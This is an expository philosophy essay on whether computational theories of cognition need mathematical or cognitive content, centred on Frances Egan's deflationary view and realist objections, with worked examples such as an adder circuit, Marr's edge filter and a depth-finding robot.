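# Mathematical content and cognitive content in computational explanation

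## What it means to say that a physical system computes something

Computational theories explain an ability by identifying a mathematical function that a system computes. Engineers explain pocket calculators this way, and many cognitive scientists do the same for seeing, reaching and navigating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* defines the computational theory of cognition as the view that the computations a system performs causally explain its behaviour. Philosophers disagree about how much such an explanation has to include, particularly whether it has to mention what the system's inner states are about.

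When someone keys 7 into a calculator, a circuit inside settles into a certain pattern of voltages. That pattern might be about the number 7 or, if the person is counting apples, about seven apples. It might also be about nothing, even though people find it convenient to read as a number. All three views have defenders when the system is a brain instead of a calculator. Understanding how they differ requires a fairly exact account of what computing is.

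### How a machine manages to add

A mathematical function assigns exactly one value to each of its arguments. Addition maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, so it maps (7, 9) to 16. The properties of addition do not depend on notation. As David Marr (1982) points out in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, 3 + 4 equals 4 + 3 whether people write the numbers in binary, Arabic or Roman numerals, and however they add them.

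Cummins (1989) observes in *Interpretational Semantics* that numbers are not states or events in any physical system, so no machine can take in two numbers and return a third. On his account, a machine that adds handles numerals, or more generally physical states that stand for numbers. On an adding machine, a sequence of button presses causes a display to light up. That relation between presses and displays is itself a function, and the machine literally carries it out, because its arguments and values are physical events. The machine adds because the presses and displays can be interpreted as numbers in a way that makes this physical function correspond to addition.

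Philosophers call the physical state or structure in such a case a *vehicle*, and what it stands for its *content*. Whatever a representation causes, it causes through its vehicle, as Egan puts it in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*. Content brings in a condition for accuracy: a state with the content "there are seven apples in the crate" is accurate if the crate holds seven. (Frances Egan is a philosopher at Rutgers University, and much of the debate turns on her account of these two notions.)

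Egan describes an adder using two mappings. An adder might be a circuit with two input registers and one output register, each with five wires.

The voltage on a wire drifts all the time, but the circuit's designer ignores most of that drift. Anything below 1 volt counts as low, anything above 4 volts counts as high, and the circuit passes quickly through the range between. Egan calls this sorting of many physical states into a few types of vehicle the *realization function*. The sorting is not arbitrary, because the types follow differences that affect what the circuit does next. Its later stages respond in the same way to 4.6 volts as to 4.9, so both count as high.

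A further mapping, the *interpretation function*, assigns numbers to types of vehicle. Here it can follow ordinary binary notation, with high read as 1 and low as 0.

| Voltages on the five wires | Type of vehicle | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2, 0.3, 4.8, 4.9, 4.6 | low, low, high, high, high | 7 |
| 0.1, 4.7, 0.4, 0.2, 4.9 | low, high, low, low, high | 9 |
| 4.8, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | high, low, low, low, low | 16 |

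So far nothing adds. One could write the same table for five wires nailed to a plank. What makes the circuit an adder is a causal fact: when the input registers go into states of the types for 7 and 9, they cause the output register to go into a state of the type for 16. More generally, write R for the realization function and I for the interpretation function. If physical states p₁ and p₂ in the input registers cause state p₃ in the output register, then

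I(R(p₃)) = I(R(p₁)) + I(R(p₂)).

This has to hold across the whole range of inputs. The single case of 7 and 9 would not distinguish an adder from a device that always outputs 16, or from one that adds 7 to whatever is in the second register. It also has to hold for sums that nobody ever enters, so Cummins frames the condition in terms of what *would* normally happen if the inputs occurred.

Real devices meet the condition only within limits. Five wires can represent numbers only up to 31, while addition has no upper limit, and Egan (2014) accepts in *How to think about mental content* that the mathematical reading of any finite adder involves some idealization. With that allowance, the recipe covers much more than addition. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, Egan writes that a computational description maps the abstract structure of the computation onto the causal structure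 that realizes it.

What the circuit computes depends on how we interpret its states. If we read high as 0 and low as 1, the same circuit computes x + y − 31 instead of x + y (the two inputs in the table become 24 and 22, and the output becomes 15). Shagrir uses cases of this general kind to challenge Egan in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*.

The symbols printed on a machine also do not settle what its states represent within it. Cummins imagines an adding machine with mislabelled buttons and crossed display wires. A display that looks like "5" still means five to anyone who reads it, but within the machine it may represent some other number. To find out which, one would have to look for a mapping under which the machine adds. An archaeologist who dug up the machine, and knew from old documents only that it was an adding machine, might do the same. Cummins thinks that, in this setting,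 a state's representing a number is just the existence of such a mapping.

### The function, the algorithm and the parts

Someone can know that a device adds without knowing how it adds. Marr uses the example of a supermarket cash register and distinguishes three levels at which a person might understand it.

The most abstract level concerns what the register computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what people expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing and adds nothing to the cost of anything else. The total does not depend on the order in which goods reach the cashier, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Buying something and then returning it for a refund leaves the customer with as much money as before. Marr says it is a theorem that these rules define addition, but a till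 that went back to zero on reaching £100 would also satisfy them. If one also requires that an item priced a penny higher adds a penny to the bill, addition is the only function left for amounts in whole pence. Marr's point survives this small correction, since one can still argue from the register's job to the function it computes without opening the machine.

The next level concerns the *algorithm*, the step-by-step procedure for getting from arguments to value, and the notation it works on. Most people learn to add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum passes 9. To add 7 and 9, someone could also start at 7 and count up nine times. Both procedures compute the same function, but at very different speeds. The notation constrains the choice of procedure. Marr notes that multiplication is fairly easy with Arabic numerals but difficult with Roman ones.

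Marr says that a till built from transistors may follow the same carrying procedure as a child with a pencil, though the two have almost no physical parts in common. He also mentions a noughts-and-crosses machine that uses a standard unbeatable algorithm and is made of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set.

Theorists disagree about whether a system needs an algorithm in order to compute. When 9 grams of salt are added to 7 on a kitchen scale, the pointer moves to 16. By the condition above, the scale adds. Cummins would resist calling this computation. On his account, to compute a function is to satisfy it by executing a program, with each step causing the next. A set mousetrap, he says, satisfies a function from trippings to snappings without computing it, and planets follow their orbits without computing them. *Computational Implementation* (2016) similarly holds that a physical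 system implements a computational model only if it moves reliably from state to state in accord with the model's instructions. Egan's condition for computing addition requires only the mapping and the causal link, although Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, adds that a fully specified theory will also propose an algorithm and describe the hardware. The difference matters more for brains than for tills, because scientists studying a brain often have a good idea of the function long before they know the steps.

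### Two kinds of content in a shop till

A till that deals in whole pounds could use the five-wire adder. A customer buys oil for £7 and cheese for £9. The cashier keys in both prices, and the output register goes into the state high, low, low, low, low. What does that state represent?

A state of a till can be said to represent the number 16. Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, calls this *mathematical content*. The inputs of a computing mechanism represent the arguments of the function it computes, and the outputs represent the values. The same state can also be said to represent what the customer owes. Egan calls this *cognitive content*, meaning content specific to the task that the mechanism helps with. The word "cognitive" fits a till badly because it comes from the theories Egan has in view, in which the task is usually something like seeing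 or reaching.

Suppose the same adder is fitted to a pair of turnstiles at a museum, so that one input register holds the count from the north door and the other the count from the south door. Its wiring and the function it computes stay the same. The state that stood for a bill of £16 now stands for sixteen visitors, and in a fruit warehouse it might stand for sixteen apples. Under the original reading of high and low, the state's mathematical content is 16 in all three settings.

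The same split appears in theories of the brain. Marr's theory of vision includes a filter that takes in the intensity of light at points on the retinal image and outputs the rate at which intensity changes across the image. Described mathematically, its input states represent an array of numbers and its output states represent rates of change over that array. Vision scientists also describe these states as representing light, and states later in processing as representing the depth and slant of surfaces. Theorists of movement likewise describe states as representing where an object is or how far a joint must turn. These are cognitive contents, which most philosophers have in mind when they talk about representation without qualification.

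### What the theory sets out to explain

A theorist begins with the *target capacity*, not the function. The target capacity is something that a creature or machine can evidently do, described in everyday terms before there is a theory of it. For the till, it is totalling the shopping. For human vision, it is seeing what is where, in a phrase of Marr's that Egan often borrows, and for the control of movement it might be grasping a cup.

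Such descriptions are usually *intentional*, which in philosophy means that they describe a state or an act as being about something. (The word does not mean "on purpose" here.) Egan's typical examples in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* are an organism knowing the three-dimensional structure of a scene and knowing the location of an object in view.

It makes sense to describe abilities this way because an ability is something one can succeed or fail at, and the everyday verbs come with a standard of success. For example, a hand that closes on the air beside a cup has not grasped the cup, and a person who mistakes a shadow for a step has not seen what is there. Describing grasping as a sequence of muscle contractions would group a reach that hits the cup with an identical reach that misses because someone has moved the cup. It would also separate left-handed from right-handed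 grasps, even though they belong to the same ability. Egan notes that theories of vision and reaching start from the assumption that people mostly succeed, and are meant to explain how they do so.

The finished theory uses different vocabulary. It may centre on the subtraction of one vector from another and never mention a cup. So the theorist still has to show why computing that function, in these surroundings, amounts to grasping the cup. In the case of the till, adding numbers amounts to totalling the bill because the cashier keys in the prices of the goods and the customer owes their sum. If the shop starts selling every second item at half price, the till will still add correctly, but the bills will be wrong because customers will no longer owe the sum of the prices keyed in.

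The positions divide over two questions. One is which kinds of content the explanation needs. For example, once a theorist has described the wiring, the function and the relevant facts about the shop, does saying that a register represents the price of the cheese explain anything more? Egan holds that mathematical content belongs to the theory and that cognitive content belongs to an informal gloss on it. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, describes realists as taking talk of representation literally and counting representations among the genuine components of the mind. On Egan's reading, Noam Chomsky would remove both kinds of content from the theory and keep only the inner structures.

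The other question is what gives a state its content. This seems easy to answer for a till, because engineers designed its registers and someone labelled its keys, but nobody labelled the neurons in a brain. Philosophers have proposed that a brain state gets its content from what regularly causes it, from what it evolved to do, from a match in structure between inner states and the world, or in part from the purposes of whoever is doing the explaining. Answering this question does not settle what an explanation of behaviour needs, because evolution might determine what a state represents even if the explanation never had to mention that content.

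We can ask whether a physical state represents a number, just as we can ask whether it represents an apple. Orlandi reports that Egan compares the mapping from physical states to numbers with measurement. If a pinch of salt has a mass of seven grams, the number 7 locates that mass on a scale, but the salt is not about the number. Orlandi wonders whether such a weak relation counts as content.

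## Egan's view: mathematical content belongs to the theory, cognitive content to a gloss

Egan (2010), in *Computational models*, described representational content as a gloss on the computational account of a cognitive process. She still uses the term, which she defines as an informal description that accompanies a theory. Her later papers add detail, and her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends the view to everyday talk about beliefs and to perceptual experience.

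On Egan's view, scientists can explain how people see edges without claiming that any brain state represents an edge. Their theory will include the fact that edges normally cause certain brain states, and it will assign numbers to those states. Saying that a state is *about* an edge helps people follow the explanation, but Egan holds that the explanation is complete without it.

### The received view and what Egan denies

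In *How to think about mental content*, Egan argues against what she calls the received view of mental representation, which she associates with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, among others. That view places three conditions on an inner state that represents something, such as one that represents an edge.

On the received view, cognitive science sorts inner states by what they represent, so a state has its content essentially. If it had represented something else, such as a shadow, or nothing at all, it would have been a different type of state. What counts as essential depends on how things are sorted. A bank sorts coins by face value, so it treats coins of different values as different types, while a scrap dealer sorts them only by their metal.

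The state must also be able to misrepresent. Smoke is a sign of fire, but smoke from something that is not burning is not a mistake. A belief that there is a fire would be mistaken in that case, and on the received view, representations in the brain can be mistaken in the same way.

Finally, what the state is about has to be fixed by some naturalistic relation, such as regular causation, that scientists can state without using meaning or representation. Egan quotes Fodor's slogan: "If aboutness is real, it must be something else." Philosophers wanted such a relation because they hoped computational science would show how meaning arises in a physical world, which a theory that took meaning for granted could not do.

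The linguist Noam Chomsky would drop both kinds of content. Egan agrees with him that talk of representing edges belongs to the informal presentation of the theory, but she thinks he was wrong to treat that presentation as dispensable and to overlook the theory's mathematical content.

In her précis of the book, Egan sets out her position in three claims. First, calling a state a representation does not presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about, such as a coffee cup or Napoleon. Second, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. Third, people always attribute content for some purpose, as a way of describing features of the mind that are not themselves about anything.

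So Egan rejects both essential content and the naturalistic relation. She still allows for error, but only relative to a gloss. She is a realist about vehicles, and compares them with genes, which molecular biologists pick out by grouping chemical structures according to what they cause. This grouping ignores much of the chemistry, but nobody concludes that genes are a fiction.

### The argument in steps

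Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends realism about content against Egan and begins by reconstructing her argument. The argument (in which "content" means cognitive content) is roughly as follows.

1. Content helps to explain a capacity if and only if it belongs to the *theory proper*, the part of a scientific theory that suffices to explain the capacity.
2. Content belongs to the theory proper only if (a) the theory sorts states into types partly by their content, and (b) a privileged naturalistic relation determines that content.
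3. Computational theories sort states by the mathematical functions they compute, and not by their content.
4. The purposes of theorists help to determine content, so no naturalistic relation determines it.
5. Therefore content does not belong to the theory proper, and it does not explain the capacity.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and either of the failures described in steps 3 and 4 would be enough to establish it. But the premise in step 2 can apply only to cognitive content. Egan puts mathematical content in the theory proper, yet she doubts that any causal or evolutionary relation connects a brain state with a number, so mathematical content would be excluded too if it had to meet condition (b). She therefore needs to give a reason for treating the two kinds of content differently.

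Egan divides them this way because she thinks the theory needs mathematical content but can do without cognitive content. On her account, describing a mechanism as computing a function already gives its states mathematical content, so a theory without that content could not appeal to a computed function. Without cognitive content, she thinks, the theory would still have everything it needs to explain the creature's success. Her argument depends on this claim of sufficiency more than Heemskerk's numbered steps suggest, and Egan's main example of it is Marr's visual filter.

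### Marr's filter on a row of six numbers

The filter helps find places in the retinal image where brightness changes sharply. A simplified version works on a single row of points. Suppose the left half of the row is dark and the right half is bright. At each inner point, the filter adds the values of the two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own value. Mathematicians write this operator as (1, −2, 1).

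| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Output | | 0 | 40 | −40 | 0 | |

At the third point the sum is 10 − 20 + 50 = 40, and at the fourth it is 10 − 100 + 50 = −40. Where brightness is constant, the output is 0. The output changes from positive to negative between the third and fourth points, where the brightness jumps. Marr calls such a change of sign a *zero-crossing*, and later stages of his model detect them.

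The filter calculates a second derivative, the rate of change of the rate of change in intensity. Egan usually says, a little loosely, that it calculates the rate at which intensity changes. Along this row, that rate is the difference between each point and the next, or 0, 0, 40, 0, 0, with a peak at the jump. The filter takes the differences between these differences, so the jump appears as a change of sign instead of a peak. This doesn't affect Egan's argument, since both descriptions are purely mathematical.

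Marr's actual filter works in two dimensions and blurs the image before looking for changes. Without blurring, a speck of noise would cause trouble. The row 10, 10, 12, 10, 10, 10 gives 2, −4, 2, 0, so one slightly bright point produces two changes of sign with no edge anywhere. Blurring replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it, which makes the effects of small specks much fainter while leaving a zero-crossing at a real step. The weights follow the bell-shaped curve known as a Gaussian. If I(x, y) is the intensity at each point, G is the Gaussian and * is the operation of averaging with those weights, known as convolution, then the output is

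∇²(G * I), where ∇²f = ∂²f/∂x² + ∂²f/∂y².

The operator ∇² is the Laplacian, which adds the second derivatives in the two directions. Applying it after blurring gives the same result as convolving the image once with the Laplacian of the Gaussian, which gives the filter its name. Kirchhoff points out in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that the formula assumes a continuous, noise-free image and infinite precision, so no group of neurons satisfies it exactly. Egan accepts this kind of idealization for both brains and pocket calculators.

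The arithmetic does not depend on the numbers measuring light. Suppose the six numbers in the table are the loudness of a sound at six successive moments. The output is again 0, 40, −40, 0, and the change of sign now marks the moment when the sound gets louder. The filter computes the same function in either setting, just as the adder would in a till or a museum's turnstiles. Egan says the filter would compute it in an auditory system, in a brain kept alive in a vat, or in a world where light behaved differently. She even finds it plausible that each of the senses has such a mechanism.

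This is her main support for the claim that computational theories sort states by function. If the filter computed some other function, it would be a different computational mechanism. If engineers moved it unaltered from a camera to a hearing aid, its cognitive contents would change and the mechanism would not. (Heemskerk adds a biological complication. Brain tissue adapts to its inputs, so a piece of visual cortex wired into another system might come to compute something else. The example needs a filter whose workings stay fixed.)

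Orlandi objects that the example begs the question. The states of a visual filter and an auditory filter may compute the same function, but realists dispute whether they are states of the same kind. Orlandi compares them to an aneroid barometer, which can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge depending on what it measures and where.

Egan's claim is about how *computational* theories sort states. Things that compute the same function can still differ for other purposes. A garage that needs a tyre gauge, for example, can't use an altimeter instead. To support her claim, Egan can cite Marr, who insisted that the mathematical description of the filter was the one that mattered theoretically. This is good evidence about the filter but much weaker evidence about cognitive science in general, where other theorists may sort states differently.

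### What the theory proper adds to the mathematics

So far the filter turns one array of numbers into another, which hardly explains how anyone sees. Egan lists five components that together make up the theory proper:

- the mathematical function that the mechanism computes, here the Laplacian of a Gaussian;
- the algorithms for computing it, which might blur the image and then compare each point with its neighbours;
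- the structures that the algorithms build and maintain, which are the vehicles;
- the processes that operate on these structures, such as one that checks whether zero-crossings found with different amounts of blurring line up;
- the *ecological component*, which consists of facts about the creature's normal environment.

The other four components apply in any environment, so a scientist could use them to predict what the filter would do even where it would be useless. The ecological component explains why the filter is useful in our surroundings, where sharp changes in intensity that show up at several levels of blurring usually have a physical cause, such as the boundary of an object or a change in the lighting. Marr's theory also relies on other facts of this sort. For example, matter holds together, so the depth of a scene varies smoothly at most points.

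Someone whose visual system relied on the filter would keep walking into walls on a planet where brightness shaded off gradually at the boundary of every object and all the sharp changes came from drifting patches of glare. The filter would still compute the Laplacian of a Gaussian, and the same algorithm would still predict each output. The person would hit walls because light behaves differently there than on Earth. According to Egan, once a scientist has described the filter and the light, no further fact about what the filter represents would help explain why people on Earth avoid walls.

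In Egan's view, the theory's ecological component contains many facts about edges, including the fact that a certain structure normally occurs when there is an edge in front of the creature. Marr names this structure EDGE, and Egan keeps the capitals to show that she means the vehicle. She remarks that he could have called it "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17". Saying that EDGE represents edges is, in her view, shorthand for the facts about when it occurs, which do not mention representation.

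A realist can accept all these facts and reply that representing an edge consists in them. On this view, a structure represents an edge if it reliably occurs when there is an edge and the creature uses it to get around. Egan answers that such facts are compatible with several different contents.

Her favourite example is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small dark moving things, usually flies. The brain state that triggers this correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things, and biologists could describe it as representing any of them. Egan thinks the choice depends on what they are trying to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its habitat, "small dark moving thing" suits an account of how its visual system works, and "frog food" draws attention to the effects of a successful catch. On her view, nothing in the frog makes one of these descriptions correct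 and the others wrong.

The facts limit which cognitive contents a theorist can assign to a system's states, and the theorist chooses among the remaining candidates according to their purposes. Egan says that someone could justifiably interpret the states as representing share prices, for example, only if the states kept track of the market, which, barring a miracle, requires a causal connection with it.

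### Visua, Twin Visua and the interplanetary textbook

Egan illustrates this selection with an example adapted from the philosopher Gabriel Segal. Visua is an imaginary mechanism that uses small differences between points in the retinal images to compute how far away things are. Its states vary with changes in depth, or edges, and the theorist who studies it informally describes those states as representing edges.

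Twin Visua is a physical duplicate of Visua on another planet, Twin Earth. It computes the same functions by the same algorithms. But light behaves differently on Twin Earth, so Twin Visua's states vary with shadows instead of edges. Keeping track of shadows helps the creatures of Twin Earth see what is around them, so Twin Visua is also a visual mechanism.

The theorist has written a popular textbook about Visua, and an editor asks for a new edition to sell on both planets. The theorist can keep the mathematics, the algorithms and the hardware, but has to replace the talk of edges, which would be false of Twin Visua. Talk of shadows would be false of Visua. So the theorist coins "edgedow" for a more general property that covers edges and shadows, and writes that the mechanism represents edgedows wherever it is.

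Sales on Earth collapse. Readers dislike the new word and have to consult an appendix to find out how detecting edgedows helps anyone on Earth to see. The editor had been considering an intergalactic edition describing what the mechanism represented in any environment, but she drops the idea and commissions a separate informal interpretation for each planet, to go with a single account of the mechanism.

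Egan argues that the theorist discovered nothing about Visua between the two editions. "Edgedow" is as scientifically respectable as "edge", and the choice between them depended on the intended readers. She concludes that a computational science meant for every possible environment would probably not assign anything like ordinary content.

The story makes a good case against essential content if one accepts Egan's way of sorting mechanisms, because a single computational description covers Visua and Twin Visua while their contents differ. It is less persuasive about the role of purposes. A realist can say that Visua represents edges, that Twin Visua represents shadows, and that "edgedow" is a vaguer description of both, much as "fuel" covers petrol and diesel. The textbook market would then affect how precisely the theorist reported the contents, but not the contents themselves. Orlandi makes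 a related point about toads and their prey. Nobody can say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but this does not show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on the explainer's interests.

In her book, Egan suggests that different contents can pick out the same inner state in physically identical twins, much as 212 on the Fahrenheit scale and 100 on the Celsius scale pick out the same temperature. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) replies that the two numbers denote a single property, whereas the twins' thoughts concern two different substances (in the standard example, water and a liquid that only looks like it). This reply seems to misplace the comparison, because for Egan the counterpart of the temperature is the inner state, which the twins do share. A better objection would be that one formula converts Fahrenheit to Celsius everywhere,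 while converting the content "edge" to the content "shadow" requires facts about how light behaves on two planets.

### What cognitive content is good for

Egan thinks vision scientists have good reasons to keep talking about representations of edges, even if the theory proper is already sufficient. Mace and Roskies note in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that she regards this way of talking as indispensable.

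The most important reason to attribute cognitive content is that it connects the mechanism with the target capacity. Describing the vectors in a theory of reaching as the positions of the cup and the hand makes it obvious why their difference is worth computing. Egan calls cognitive content the "connective tissue" between the descriptions of the mechanism and the capacity.

Talk of content also helps people keep track of a long process. Changes in depth, surface slant, reflectance or lighting can all produce the structure EDGE. Listing these causes when describing an early stage of processing would only confuse the reader. So the theorist may say that a zero-crossing represents a discontinuity *in the image*, and start to mention surfaces and depths when describing later stages. The change from describing the image to describing the scene shows readers how far the process has got.

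A gloss also lets us sort a mechanism's runs into accurate ones and mistakes. In dim light, a shadow may produce EDGE. The filter has computed its usual function, and in the theory proper the only unusual thing about the run is its cause. The run was a mistake if EDGE means "edge", but it was accurate under the interplanetary interpretation, because a shadow is an edgedow. A realist would say that this counts against the interpretation, since the person really has mistaken a shadow for an edge. For Egan, though, states have accuracy conditions only relative to some gloss.

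Finally, content can guide research before there is much of a theory. A vision scientist may suppose that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges, and then investigate which structures are involved and what makes them respond. Researchers may not yet know what function the cells compute. Egan describes the content as a temporary placeholder and concedes that "gloss" is not really the right word for it yet, because there may be little or no theory to gloss.

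Mace and Roskies think that this last use undermines the whole division. A brain contains an enormous number of overlapping signals, and nothing marks some of them out as vehicles. Researchers find a vehicle by looking for activity that correlates with something they can vary or measure, such as a feature of a stimulus. They provisionally take the activity to represent that feature, then revise their ideas about the vehicle, its content and its function together. For instance, they might start by thinking that a cell's firing rate matters, and later decide that the vehicle is the timing of its firing or the activity of a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies say that if attributing content is so important in finding the vehicles, placing it outside the theory is a merely verbal manoeuvre.

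In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that they have confused content with the evidence for it. Which feature an experimenter varies is an objective fact, and that feature's causal relation to the cell's activity belongs to the theory proper. Whether such facts determine what the cell represents, independently of the theorist's purposes, is a separate question. She adds that a provisional idea about a structure's content may help researchers find the structure even if that content is not one of its essential properties.

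Egan is right that an account of what people found need not include how they found it. A prospector may discover a seam of copper by following a legend, but a geological description of the seam will not include the legend. This does not answer a further point from Mace and Roskies, however. If researchers adjust the vehicle and its content together, and several combinations fit the data equally well, then the researchers' purposes may help determine what counts as a vehicle. Egan would then have trouble remaining a realist about vehicles while treating content as partly a matter of purpose.

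### Does explaining an intentional ability take an intentional explanation?

A commenter on Egan's précis argues that because theorists describe the target capacity in intentional terms, that description must be part of the explanation too. The theorist has to pick the relevant correlations between a brain and its surroundings out of countless others, which she can do only if she already has some idea of what the system is doing.

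Egan agrees about the starting point and that relevance depends partly on what the theorist wants to explain, but she denies that the resulting explanation has to be intentional. The theorist forms and tests hypotheses about which features of the environment correlate with success, without first assuming that any inner state is about those features.

The commenter's inference fails as it stands. People ask why the milk has gone off because they want to drink it, and "gone off" means roughly that it is no longer fit to drink. The explanation involves bacteria and lactic acid. Their interest in drinking milk determined which question they asked, but it is not part of the chemistry. Egan gives the example of biochemists, who explain life through molecular processes. Anyone who expected a special vital force may feel that they have left out what they were meant to explain.

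The commenter goes further and argues that even calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" interprets it, because a physiologist could describe the same processes in the frog without mentioning prey. So if purposes affect what counts as relevant, they affect the theory as well as the gloss. Egan can answer that purposes may lead a scientist to study one set of causes in the frog and ignore another, but those causes operate whether or not anyone is interested in them. This answer depends on her realism about vehicles, so it fails if her reply to Mace and Roskies fails.

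A harder problem is whether the finished theory explains the ability it set out to explain. Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, quotes a passage from Egan's book in which Egan says that the causal processes in the theory proper show how a creature's activity is directed at things in the world, but that this directedness has no determinate content or correctness conditions. Adding an intentional gloss gives "full-blooded representation". But seeing what is where is an ability to get things right, so if only the gloss supplies a standard of correctness, the theory proper seems not to fully explain that ability.

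Egan gets around this by explaining success in terms that do not involve content. This works well for grasping a cup, because the hand closing around the cup is a physical event that a camera could record. Seeing is harder to explain this way, because someone can see a cup correctly while sitting still, and their success then seems to consist in getting things right rather than in doing anything. Egan could say that to see correctly is to be in the state that edges and surfaces normally cause, and that would help the person act now if they needed to. A realist will answer that this describes accurate representation in other words.

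Chirimuuta agrees with Egan that attempts to reduce meaning to causal relations have gone wrong, but draws a different conclusion. If scientific explanations deal only in causes from the outset, aboutness is bound to be missing from them. Its absence from the theory proper would then be no reason to think that ordinary beliefs and perceptions are less about the world than they seem to be.

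## The realist view: what states represent is part of the explanation

Content realists hold that inner states have their contents regardless of the interests of whoever describes them, and that these contents help to explain what a creature does. They need not think that a state's content is essential to it. A key would have opened a different door if a locksmith had fitted the lock elsewhere, but the fact that it opens this door still explains how someone got in. Realists think that what a brain state represents can explain behaviour in much the same way.

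### How a robot finds out that a cup is 120 centimetres away

In 1994 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke raised a worry close to Chirimuuta's. Psychologists want to explain how people come to be in states with content, such as seeing a cup as near enough to grasp. If computation depends only on the non-semantic properties of inner states, a computational theory explains how one inner state leads to another. Peacocke could not see what role content would play in that explanation.

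Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) tried to remove the worry. Peacocke replied in *Computation as Involving Content* (1999) that certain questions about *how* something happens can be answered only by explanations that mention content. He thinks only these explanations support counterfactuals about content (claims about what a system would have represented in other circumstances) and have the generality of psychological explanations.

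Depth perception makes a good test. A cup's image falls at slightly different places in the two eyes, and this difference, called the *disparity*, gets smaller as the cup gets further away. For a simplified robot with two parallel cameras, the geometry is

distance = separation × focal length ÷ disparity.

If the lenses are 6 cm apart and each is 2 cm in front of its sensor, a disparity of 0.1 cm means that the cup is 6 × 2 ÷ 0.1 = 120 cm away. How does the robot find this out?

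A realist would say that the robot represents the disparity as 0.1 cm and infers that the cup is 120 cm away. Egan would say that the mechanism divides 12 by its input, so a state of the type assigned to 0.1 causes a state of the type assigned to 120. She would add that light travels in straight lines and the lenses are 6 cm apart, so the first state normally occurs when the disparity is 0.1 cm and the second when something is 120 cm away. The second state also makes the robot's arm extend by 120 cm. These facts explain how the robot grasps the cup, and one can state them all without mentioning representation.

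Egan can also match the realist's counterfactuals. The realist says that if the robot had represented the disparity as 0.2 cm, it would have represented the cup as 60 cm away. Egan can say that the state for 0.2 would have caused the state for 60, and then say what normally accompanies each state. Her version also covers some cases that are awkward for the realist. She points out that if light travelled along bent paths, a device like this would still give the same mathematical output, but nobody could interpret it as a distance.

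On generality, the two views are more evenly matched. Egan argues that a theory covers more cases when it sorts mechanisms without regard to their surroundings, as when it treats a visual filter and an identical auditory one as the same device. But content can also group systems that the mathematics separates. A bat locates a moth 120 cm away by multiplying the echo's delay, about 7 milliseconds, by half the speed of sound. It computes a different function from the robot, yet a psychologist may want to say that both represent a target as 120 cm away and therefore travel or reach that far. To group the two, Egan would have to use what their states correlate with. The ecological component lets her do so, but then the generality does not come from the mathematics.

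Peacocke had anticipated an appeal to the environment. He thought it might explain how a creature interacts with its surroundings, but he had asked for an explanation of why the creature is in states that involve relations to those surroundings. Egan answers that scientists need not preserve the everyday way of sorting mental states. She adds that anyone who hopes to explain how a state can be about something must eventually appeal to things that aren't about anything.

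However, the 1999 article gave content a larger role than Egan gives it now. She wrote there that we can explain how the visual system detects depth only if we interpret its states as representing things in the scene. We learn from the interpretation, she said, that the states vary with depth. She has since moved this fact into the theory proper, so the gloss now adds little except the word "represents".

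Mathematics and environment together answer Peacocke's question if he is asking how the robot reaches the cup. If he is asking how one of its states comes to be *about* a distance, Egan answers that a state is about a distance when the interpretation suited to its actual surroundings assigns it that content. A realist will find this unsatisfying, but in doing so assumes that there is a further fact to explain, which Egan denies.

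Peacocke extends his argument to Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. An example shows why one might think the rules do not settle what such a machine computes. Suppose a machine adds a 0 to the right-hand end of a row of digits, so that 101 becomes 1010. In ordinary binary notation, it has doubled 5 to make 10. If the units are on the left instead, both rows stand for 5 and the machine has left the number unchanged. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that computation involves only rules and symbols. Egan avoids it because she agrees that naming the mathematical function already involves an interpretation. However, *Content, computation and externalism* argues that content also helps determine which of a system's several formal structures is its computational one.

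### Why someone expects a ball to roll

Matthen (2014), in *Representationalism Defended*, a comment on Egan that he first delivered in 2012, looks for the explanatory role of content in how people respond to what they see. He starts with a type of cell in the retina that fires faster when light falls on the centre of its patch and slower when light falls on the surrounding ring. We can imitate it on a row of three points by doubling the value at the centre and subtracting the values on either side. This is the filter (1, −2, 1) with its signs reversed. If light counts as 1 and darkness as 0, an edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right has these effects:

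| Left, centre, right | Output |
| --- | --- |
| light, light, light | 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 |
| dark, light, light | 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 |
| dark, dark, light | 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 |
| dark, dark, dark | 0 |

The output is 1 when the edge is just to the left of the centre, −1 when it is just to the right, and 0 otherwise. Matthen defines a function with the same three values and agrees with Egan that computing it differs from representing an edge in the world. He thinks scientists need both descriptions.

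His main example comes from later in visual processing. When someone looks at a ball, their visual system goes into a state that Matthen calls C. Carefully arranged lighting can also produce C when there is no ball. The brain goes through the same steps both times, so an account of those steps does not show that the person was right the first time and wrong the second.

Matthen therefore looks at what people do when they are in state C. They cup their hands to pick the object up, and if it is on a slope they expect it to roll. Suppose that children develop these responses in the Arctic, on the prairie and in the rainforest, even if they have seen few spheres. Matthen would conclude that the visual system innately treats C as a sign of a sphere. An observer who says that C represents a sphere would then be describing the system, not just adding commentary.

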